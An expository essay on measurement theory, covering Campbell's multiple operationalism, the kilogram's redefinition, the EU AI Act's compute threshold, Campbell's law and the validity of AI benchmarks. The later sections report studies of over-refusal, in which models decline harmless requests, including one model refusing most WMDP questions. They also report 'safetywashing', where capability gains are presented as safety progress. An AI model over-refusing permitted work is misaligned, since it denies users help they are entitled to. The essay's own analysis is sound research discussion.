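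Campbell's recommendation to use several fallible measurements depends on a version of Borsboom's requirement. He had to assume that the quantity affects each measurement at least a little, since otherwise they would have nothing to converge on. The quantity did not have to be the only cause, or even the largest one.

Campbell may not need a quantity to cause every measurement of it. The present expansion rate of the universe did not produce the sound waves that left their pattern in the microwave background. We can infer the present rate from that pattern only because, according to ΛCDM, the same ingredients of the universe determine both. For this reason, Birrer and colleagues call the early-universe value a prediction. Campbell could still use it as a check, because the link is an empirical claim that may turn out to be false. But he would have to defend the theory behind the link as well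 as the telescope.

Campbell's multiple operationalism still applies to formative quantities, because each component can have several measurements of its own. For example, a midwife can count a baby's heartbeats with a stethoscope, and a monitor can record them electrically. If the baby's heart rate and skin colour disagree, the baby may have a strong heart and poor circulation in its hands and feet. But if the stethoscope gives 140 beats per minute and the monitor gives 70, the equipment should be checked, because both are measuring the same heart rate.

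## Single definitions and multiple measurements compared

Several instruments are better than one for finding out what is true, because a second instrument can expose a fault in the first. If a stethoscope and a monitor disagree about a baby's heart rate, the midwife knows that something is wrong, but she still has to write one number on the chart. People also measure things to tell others exactly what they found, to share common units and to apply rules, and a well-chosen single definition is often better for these purposes.

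### Telling others exactly what one found

Psychiatrists in North America mostly use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines each disorder by a list of symptoms and behaviours. For major depression, a patient must have at least five of nine symptoms. Bradburn and colleagues explain that these definitions are meant to help psychiatrists who see the same patient agree more often on the diagnosis and communicate more easily, without first having to agree on what depression is.

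The drawback is that two patients with this diagnosis may share only one symptom, because each needs only five of the nine (5 + 5 − 9 = 1). Bradburn and colleagues think that DSM categories are less helpful in research, presumably because they group together people who are ill for different reasons. Suppose a drug improves the scores of half the patients in a trial by 10 points and does nothing for the rest. The average improvement is 5 points, and doctors do not learn which patients should take the drug.

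An exact definition also helps only readers who know which one the writer used. The American Heart Association long regarded blood pressure up to about 140/90 as normal, but another American institute set the limit at 120/80 in 2003. A reading of 130/85 is normal by the first standard but not by the second. If a country switched from the first to the second, many more people would be classified as having abnormal blood pressure, even though nobody's blood pressure had changed.

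Researchers can also use several measurements to develop a standard one. The US National Institutes of Health did this for patients' quality of life, which researchers had been measuring with many questionnaires, some of them poor. Its PROMIS project revised the questions, tried the new scales on large populations and checked them against clinical assessments and patients' own reports. Researchers can now judge treatments by the same scales. But one treatment for a neurological disease may aim to improve mobility and another to relieve pain, so trials still use different scales and are hard to compare. Bradburn and colleagues see a general conflict here between measures that fit one purpose closely and measures broad enough to let knowledge accumulate.

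### A cylinder that could not be wrong

A single definition is most needed when many parties have to use the same unit. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder kept at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. Laboratories everywhere compared their weights with it through a chain of copies. No measurement could show that the cylinder was too light, because its mass was one kilogram by definition.

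The BIPM also kept six official copies. By the early 1990s, many of them had gained mass relative to the cylinder, at roughly 50 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per century. According to EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IMAGE)*, nobody really knows why.

A balance compares two masses, so the weighings revealed only a difference:

observed change = change in the copy − change in the cylinder

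A result of +50 micrograms could mean that the copy gained 50, that the cylinder lost 50, or that the copy gained 80 and the cylinder gained 30. The definition set the cylinder's change to zero, so officially the copy had gained 50. If the cylinder had in fact lost 50 micrograms through wear, the official mass of everything else, including the Earth, would have risen by 5 parts in 100 million.

A strict operationalist could accept this result, but it still made sense to ask whether the cylinder had lost atoms, whatever the word "kilogram" meant. The drift of many copies in the same direction was weak evidence that it had. A single change in the cylinder would explain the drift, but the copies could also have gained mass for a shared reason, since they were made of the same alloy and the BIPM stored and washed them in similar ways. If the cylinder and all six copies had lost mass at the same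 rate, no comparison among them would have shown it.

Before using the cylinder in 2014, BIPM staff cleaned it with solvent and steam, which removed 16.8 micrograms, and only then counted it as exactly one kilogram. They cleaned it because they regarded dirt as a source of error, much as a designer balances a galvanometer's needle to reduce error. An operationalist can still include the cleaning in the operation.

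The 2014 weighings did not confirm the drift. Since 1991, the official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram relative to the cylinder, whereas the earlier rate would have produced a change of about 10. But the BIPM found that the working standards it used for everyday calibrations had lost mass, which made its mass values 35 micrograms too high. The year before, it had estimated the uncertainty of those values at 7 micrograms. Laboratories therefore received inaccurate calibrations even though the cylinder's mass was correct by definition.

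### Two unlike methods and one constant

Metrologists (specialists in measurement) wanted to replace the cylinder with something that could not wear out or get dirty. They chose the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Its unit combines the kilogram, the metre and the second. The metre and the second already had definitions that did not depend on the cylinder, so setting an exact numerical value for h would also define the kilogram.

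Before metrologists could redefine the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, h, they had to measure h in terms of the old kilogram. If they had chosen a value that was wrong by one part in a million, the new kilogram would have differed from the old one by a milligram, and every precise mass value in the world would have needed correcting.

One method uses a Kibble balance, in which an electromagnetic force on a coil holds up a weight. If m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, B the strength of the magnetic field, L the length of the wire and I the current,

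mg = BLI

B and L are hard to measure accurately enough. The experimenter therefore moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage, U = BLv. Combining the two equations eliminates both quantities:

mgv = UI

Physicists measure the voltage and current using quantum effects whose size depends on h. This gives m = khf₁f₂/(gv), where f₁ and f₂ are frequencies and k is a number known exactly.

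The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28, about 9.4 cm across. The atoms form a repeating pattern of cubes with eight atoms each, so a sphere of volume V contains 8V/a³ atoms, where a is the side of a cube, measured with X-rays. A one-kilogram sphere contains about 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. Multiplying this number by the mass of one atom, which other experiments relate very precisely to h, gives the mass of the sphere.

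The two methods have different weaknesses, which is what Campbell recommended. A wrong value for local gravity would spoil the result from the balance but not the count of atoms. Carbon impurities or a misjudged surface layer would spoil the count but not the result from the balance.

The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) set the conditions for the change. CCM (2013) required consistent values of h from at least three independent experiments that together used both methods, with uncertainties of no more than 50 parts in a billion. At least one experiment had to reach 20 parts in a billion. For a kilogram, 50 parts in a billion is 50 micrograms, about as much as the copies had seemed to drift in a century.

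The results in Wood and Pachucki (2017), in *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants*, included these:

| Experiment | Method | Uncertainty, in parts per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Kibble balance | 9.1 |
| United States | Kibble balance | 13 |
| France | Kibble balance | 57 |
| International team, new crystal | Silicon sphere | 12 |
| Japan, older crystal | Silicon sphere | 24 |

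Four of the five met the limit of 50, and three met the limit of 20. But the result from the new crystal differed by about 29 parts in a billion from the results of both the Japanese sphere and the Canadian balance. One sphere agreed better with a balance than with the other sphere, so the disagreement was not simply between balances and spheres. The task group did not know the cause. It increased the uncertainty of its recommended value from 6 to 10 parts in a billion, which made the data acceptably consistent.

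The 2013 conditions required "consistent values". CCM (2017) omitted the word "consistent" when it listed this condition as satisfied, and acknowledged that the most precise results failed a standard statistical test of consistency. It recommended the redefinition anyway because it expected the value of h to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. The CIPM, the international committee that supervises the BIPM, also considered the agreed conditions satisfied (*Proceedings of the 106th meeting*, 2017).

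This decision was reasonable because the immediate purpose was to keep the new kilogram close enough to the old one to avoid inconveniencing anyone. But someone who wanted to know the new sphere's true mass would have had good reason to wait.

The new definition of the kilogram took effect on 20 May 2019. It fixes the value of the Planck constant, h, and prescribes no procedure, so it is not an operational definition in Bridgman's sense. Mass can be measured with any sufficiently accurate experiment that relates it to h. The definition settles what "one kilogram" means, but finding the mass of a piece of metal still requires several fallible methods.

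These methods do not yet agree well enough for each country to rely on its own measurements. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *CCM.M-K8.2024 Realization of the kilogram*, explain that laboratories will use a consensus value until the CCM considers the agreement satisfactory. The BIPM coordinates this value, based on comparisons between laboratories. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, with six Kibble balances, a related device called a joule balance and three silicon-sphere experiments. Under BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026), laboratories must subtract 12 micrograms from mass values based on the old cylinder, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. The claim that the cylinder is 12 micrograms too light may not be true, given this uncertainty, but it would have made no sense before 2019, when the cylinder defined the kilogram.

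Calibrations now look less precise. BIPM gives a typical uncertainty of 5 micrograms relative to the old cylinder and 21 micrograms relative to the consensus value. But the 5-microgram figure left out any change in the cylinder itself, because the definition treated that change as zero.

### A legal threshold for AI models

Rules also need definitions that people can apply. The European Union's AI Act gives companies extra duties if their general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". For example, they must test the models for dangers and report serious incidents. These duties are mainly meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model is presumed to be this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

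The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but the consolidated law of that date kept this threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

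A company can estimate its position with simple arithmetic. A common approximation is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *Neu*, a German trade article, cites the same figure from Austria's regulator. According to the law's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, companies have to reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. A battery of capability tests could not give this early warning, because the finished model would not yet exist.

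The threshold is more predictable than accurate. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission itself calling training compute an "imperfect proxy" when discussing the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. *Neu* similarly objects that an efficient model below the higher threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

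The errors also change over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ in two years and will then fall below the threshold. If leading companies also keep training with more computation, a model just above 10²⁵ will fall far behind the most advanced ones. The threshold would therefore cover too few models if the concern is a particular dangerous ability, and too many if the concern is being at the frontier. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but each update makes it less predictable.

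The law partly deals with these errors by allowing exceptions in both directions. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the computation used and the kinds of input and output. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission adds that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive.

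The law thus treats computation as a fallible sign of capability, which is closer to Campbell's view than to a definition. But the criteria are unweighted, so a company whose model is below the threshold cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate it. A company whose model is above the threshold has to argue for an exception. If it fails, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A fixed threshold with exceptions seems better than a fixed threshold or a list of criteria alone, provided that the Commission looks for dangerous models below the threshold.

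### Campbell's law

A company that wants to avoid the extra duties can also stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes the general problem, now called Campbell's law. The more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more reason people have to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it should monitor.

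Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who were behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors defended themselves with what Campbell called an "operational-definitionalist argument". They said that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, and that they had produced them.

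If achievement is by definition the score on that test, the contractors were right. We can explain what they did wrong only if the score merely indicates what the children should have learned. Campbell thought that the same kind of test could be a good indicator when teachers aimed at general competence. When people were paid for the scores, the scores stopped indicating what the children had learned.

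Pressure to improve a measure can corrupt the activity being measured as well as the number. Some American police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Campbell describes burglars who received lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they probably had not committed. This raised the recorded share of crimes solved, and a burglar who had committed many crimes could receive a lighter sentence than one who had committed only one.

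Campbell noted that he and many others assumed using several imperfect indicators would reduce the problem. If Texarkana had prepared five different tests and chosen one by lot after the lessons ended, teaching the answers to one test would have helped only one time in five. Teaching the answers to all five would have taken so long that the contractors might have found it easier to teach the subject. But using five tests would not have prevented tricks that work on every test, such as encouraging weak pupils to stay home on test day.

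Campbell also mentioned that V. F. Ridgway had doubted in 1956 whether several indicators would help. An example from Soviet industry shows why they might not. When officials judged nail factories by the total weight they produced, the factories made the largest nails, and when officials counted the nails, the factories made the smallest. Even with both targets, a factory that had to make a million nails weighing 10 tonnes in total could make 990,000 nails of 1 gram and 10,000 spikes of 901 grams. It would meet both targets exactly without producing one ordinary 10-gram nail. A third measure, such as how many nails builders want to buy, would be harder to satisfy this way.

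### Choosing the favourable measure

Several measures also give their user more ways to mislead. Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If she reports only that outcome, readers will think she has found good evidence. The chance of a false positive would have been 5% if she had chosen a single outcome in advance. Triangulation therefore requires her to report the measures that disagree as well as those that agree.

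The problem remains when the outcomes are combined into one number. Bradburn and colleagues discuss a British trial in which intensive control of blood sugar reduced a composite of diabetic complications by 12%. The composite included sudden death, heart attacks and strokes, but most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the retina. The number of patients who lost vision did not change significantly. Someone who read only the composite result could easily have thought the treatment prevented heart attacks.

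The weights may also determine which hospital ranks first. Suppose hospital A scores 90 for survival and 60 for waiting times, while hospital B scores 80 and 75. A has the higher total if survival gets more than 60% of the weight, and B does if it gets less. Each hospital's director can therefore choose weights that seem reasonable and put their own hospital first.

Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results prevents this, as when the specialists on the Hubble constant voted in advance on which measurements to include. But weights fixed in advance can still be wrong. The Hamilton depression scale, for example, gives up to 4 points for suicidal thoughts or acts, 6 for insomnia and 4 for fidgeting. Bradburn and colleagues cite Stegenga's observation that a drug might improve patients' scores just by helping them sleep and fidget less. Researchers cannot adjust the scale's weights to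 suit their results, because the weights are the same in every trial, but they can still test a sedative and report that it relieves depression.

Publishing the weights early also lets the hospitals work on whichever points are easiest to gain. An evaluator could instead deposit the weights with an outsider and publish them with the results. This would stop her from changing them and, at least in the first year, stop the hospitals from exploiting them. However, keeping the weights secret is unfair if the hospitals need to know the rules to follow them, which is why a secret threshold would make a poor law.

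### What extra measurements cost

Using several methods also takes money and time. At least twelve Kibble balance projects were under development in 2017, and the latest comparison of kilogram experiments lasted from September 2024 to December 2025. A grocer doesn't need this precision, since 12 micrograms is far less than the weight of a grain of sugar. He needs a scale that agrees with his customers' scales, and a shared definition with occasional inspections is enough for that.

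A regulator can save money by using a cheap measure to decide where to use expensive ones. Suppose companies release 1,000 AI models, 40 of them above the compute threshold, and a full set of tests costs €200,000 per model. Testing every model would cost €200 million, and testing only the 40 would cost €8 million. If the regulator also tested 60 models chosen at random from the 960 below the threshold, the total would be €20 million. The regulator would probably miss a single dangerous model among the 960, but would have a good chance of discovering that such models were common there.

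## Whether AI benchmarks measure what they are named for

People who compare AI models usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, has about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the percentage of final answers it gets right. Companies report such scores as measurements of reasoning, knowledge or freedom from bias.

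### How a test becomes a definition

GSM8K is a set of math word problems built to find out where language models fail at multi-step mathematical reasoning. HELM, a large comparison of language models by researchers at Stanford, later listed it under "reasoning". Once a leaderboard has a column with that heading, a company can announce that its new model reasons ten points better than the old one, when it knows only that the new model solved more word problems. People can end up practicing definitional operationalism without arguing for it if they stop asking what else could raise the score, such as similar problems in the training data.

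Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems in a reasoning benchmark, but only 60% after someone changes the names and numbers in them. Most people would say that the model reasons less well than its first score suggested, so they were using the score as evidence of reasoning ability, not as its definition.

HELM's reasoning category also includes solving logic puzzles from a law school admission test, choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, judging whether two database records describe the same thing, and filling in a missing table entry. These tasks may all depend on one ability, but grouping them under one heading is not evidence that they do.

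In "Measuring What Matters" (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine how researchers justify such names in 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. The papers often left the ability being tested undefined or relied on a disputed definition, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark without a definition can still be useful, as Boring thought intelligence tests were. But if two reasoning benchmarks disagree and neither defines reasoning, nobody can tell whether one is faulty or their creators meant different things by the word.

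### Fifty-three models and 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's 1959 criteria to 56 benchmarks, on which they tested 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen benchmarks concerned capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 concerned safety, including bias, ethics, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. Benchmark papers describe their aims in many different ways, so they grouped similar descriptions under one label.

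They dropped four benchmarks that could not rank the models reliably because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. They dropped four more because the scores depended too much on answer format. On one of these, bAbI, the instructions required a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had a two-step route, such as "west north", as their answer. A model that followed the instructions could not get these questions right, and 47 models missed all of them.

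For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks, and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8. Only the order matters, so two benchmarks can have a correlation of 1 even if one is much harder.

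They also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks where each answer was simply right or wrong. They used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(trait − difficulty))

where the trait is a number for each model and the difficulty is a number for each question. A model whose trait equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one unit more raises the chance to 73%.

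For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted two versions of this equation to 80% of the answers. One version gave each model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate trait for each. They then checked how well each version predicted the other 20%. They used AUC, the chance that a version gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If two traits predict the answers only slightly better than one, the benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

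| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Knowledge and reasoning

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, which is evidence of convergent validity. But excluding summarisation, which was distinct, benchmarks with different labels agreed just as well. The average correlation within a label equalled the average between labels to two decimal places. The individual answers gave the same result. Modelling them with two traits instead of one helped slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark (0.011) than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016). Desai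 and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts.

This does not prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability in AI models. Both may increase with model size, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. Among the models with published sizes, the largest had over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Bigger models tend to know more and reason better, so almost any two capability tests will rank such a mixed group similarly. Testing ten leading models of similar size might separate the two abilities more clearly.

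Desai and colleagues' test procedure may also have blurred the distinction. They generally limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens, which is enough for a letter but not for written reasoning. On the MATH benchmark, they told models to give only the final answer. Without written reasoning, a model may depend more on recall, as a student would if she had to answer a logic puzzle at once without scrap paper.

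### Safety benchmarks with the same label

Safety benchmarks agreed much less with others of the same label than capability benchmarks did. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks had correlations around zero or below. A good result on one bias test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

Desai and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the tests are badly made, because bias may consist of several separate failings. They compare such concepts to the Apgar score for newborns, whose five signs need not correlate. The comparison is reasonable, but midwives check all five signs. If bias is like the Apgar score, a company that reports one bias benchmark has measured only one part of bias.

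An earlier worry was that some benchmarks named for safety measure general capability instead. In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety.

Desai and colleagues partly confirm this. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks. The average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04, so this is better evidence that the safety benchmarks have little in common than that they all measure capability. The evidence that they measure capability is clearer for ethics benchmarks. The gain from using two traits was 0.012 when an ethics benchmark was paired with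 a capability benchmark, the same as when two capability benchmarks with the same label were paired.

More capable models generally got worse safety scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour. This is unsurprising for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, since a model that can answer more biology and chemistry questions will also answer more of the dangerous ones. WMDP scores are also ambiguous because Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. If it had got 90% of the other 334 right, its score would have been 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

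### Refusing too little and too much

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. Researchers therefore introduced over-refusal benchmarks, which contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. Benchmarks with different labels generally did not separate into distinct traits, and these two kinds were the clearest exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using two traits instead of one also improved the prediction of answers more for this pair than for any other pair of labels.

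This shows that a developer needs both scores, but it is weaker evidence that they reflect two separate traits. If models differed only in how readily they refuse, a cautious model would do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, so one trait is enough to produce a negative correlation. The single-trait version of the equation cannot represent this, because a higher value of the trait has to raise the chance of success on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues dealt with the same problem for privacy and unsafe behaviour by reversing the scores before comparing them with capability scores. Reversing the over-refusal scores too would show how much of the 0.062 gain remains.

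A correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, which leaves some room for a second trait. A model that understands requests well can refuse to explain how to make a bomb and still explain how to "kill" a computer process. Two models that refuse equally often can therefore differ in how well they choose what to refuse.

### The effect of the scoring format

In AI benchmarks, method variance can come from the question format and the scoring method. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, some require an exact word or number, and others let the model write freely and have another language model, called an LLM judge, grade the reply.

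Desai and colleagues used reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to estimate how much a shared label and a shared format each added to the correlation between two benchmarks. When they treated the three formats separately, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058.

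These figures probably overstate the effect of format. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used an LLM judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate. The two-way comparison also counts reasoning and comprehension benchmarks as sharing a format, so if they agree because both depend on general ability, that agreement will look like an effect of format. Campbell and Fiske avoided this problem by measuring every trait with every method, but nobody designed AI benchmarks to cover every combination of concept and format.

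SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice test, was the exception among the refusal benchmarks. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with an LLM judge, and it correlated at 0.50 with the law school puzzles. In the analysis of individual answers, however, SGBench-mcq and the puzzles looked less alike, because using two traits improved the prediction for this pair by 0.030, more than for most pairs of a safety and a capability benchmark. Desai and colleagues do not treat either result as decisive.

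Bias benchmarks provide better evidence. Several of them score racial bias and gender bias separately. If the scores measured what they are named for, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the race and gender scores from a single benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. The agreement within a benchmark therefore seems to come mostly from the benchmark itself. A general tendency to stereotype cannot easily explain it, because that would also make different benchmarks agree.

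### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is one of the best-known bias benchmarks. In a typical item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it misreads the text.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that BBQ accuracy correlated with scores on reasoning tasks. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with newer models. In absolute value, BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues also note that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported for some recent commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

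The difference alone would be weak evidence, because bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that many would agree better with a test of something else. But BBQ's questions give a reason to expect that it depends on careful reading. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. One makes 50 mistakes that fit a stereotype and 50 that go against it, while the other makes 95 and 5. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second shows a clear bias. BBQ has a separate bias score meant to measure the direction of the mistakes, but companies report it less often than accuracy.

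Another supposed bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, is closer to a test of knowledge. The model must predict from a person's age, education, race and sex whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how far its answers differ between groups, so a model that predicts a high income for 30% of men and 15% of women has a gap of 15 percentage points. A model that has learned real differences in income will probably show a larger gap than one that guesses at random, and so appear more biased. Whether using such knowledge is unfair depends on the purpose, since it would be unfair in a loan decision but appropriate in a history lesson.

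Comparing correlations between benchmarks can also provide evidence that a benchmark measures what it is named for. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

Older, weaker models do not account for these results. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth kept its direction but was less certain because the groups were smaller. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 among the older models to 0.38 among the newer ones. All nine results also held when the researchers replaced the default LLM judge on four benchmarks. The study covered only tests with a single question and answer, so it does not show whether the same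 problems affect tests in which a model works for hours with software tools.

### Whether one ability explains the scores

Desai and colleagues say that a single general ability may drive performance on many benchmarks, and that they did not remove its effect. Two pairs of benchmarks can then be equally correlated for different reasons. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with general ability, and at 0.72 with each other. General ability alone would produce a correlation of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they share something more. A third reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark also correlate at 0.72, but their correlations with general ability are 0.9 and 0.8. Since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, general ability accounts for their whole correlation. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main common dimension from every benchmark and then comparing what is left.

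*AI Cartography* (2026) points out that many leaderboards tacitly treat each benchmark as the measure of a separate ability, unrelated to the others. No recent data support that assumption. Researchers disagree about whether one general ability is enough to explain the scores or several are needed.

In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the scores better than one. Newer studies mostly find a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so each shared at least 58% of its variance with the factor.

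*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one main dimension in the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks. All five contributed to it almost equally. The paper describes coding and difficult general knowledge as nearly independent, because the correlation between one benchmark of each was only 0.04. But its analysis included correlations based on as few as five models, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with almost any true value.

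Creative tasks show a similar pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found a factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor still explained 76.8% after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). They concluded that creativity is more than reasoning ability.

This conclusion depends on how well they measured reasoning. Suppose creativity scores depend on nothing but general ability and chance, and two of them each correlate with that ability at 0.9. They then correlate with each other at 0.81. If the reasoning test is a poor measure of general ability, with a correlation of 0.5, each creativity score correlates with it at 0.45. Removing its effect leaves

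(0.81 − 0.45²) / (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.76

so the two scores still agree strongly, although there is no separate creative ability. A broader and more accurate measure of general capability would make a better test.

Even the best of these results do not show that one ability causes the scores. Thomson's dice produced a general factor without any general ability, and AI companies may also produce one without it. A company with more money can use more computation and collect more data for coding, mathematics and writing at once, so its models improve at all three even if each skill depends on different training.

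Training one ability alone is hard with children but easier with AI models. Researchers can copy a model, train one copy on mathematics, and compare the two copies on coding and writing. If the trained copy improves only at mathematics, the correlations between abilities across models mostly reflect how companies build the models.

Finding a common factor in benchmark scores also does not show that the benchmarks predict useful work. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared structural tests of validity, which check how scores fit together, with predictive tests, which check whether scores predict something else. The two kinds of test gave conflicting results on economic benchmarks for the leading models.

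### An average and an estimate

Two organisations combine benchmark scores into widely quoted numbers. The company Artificial Analysis takes an average with weights it has chosen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

| Category, 25% each | Tests and their weights |
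|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase gives a model tasks from business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Its LLM judges come from three companies, which reduces the risk that the scores will favour one company's models. In Campbell's terms, the judges have different biases. But the index is less varied than its four categories suggest. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science both require a model to work by typing commands into a computer, so a quarter of the index depends on this skill.

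The research organisation Epoch AI instead estimates an unseen "general capability" from whatever scores are available. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

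C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer program finds the values of all three that best fit the scores. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

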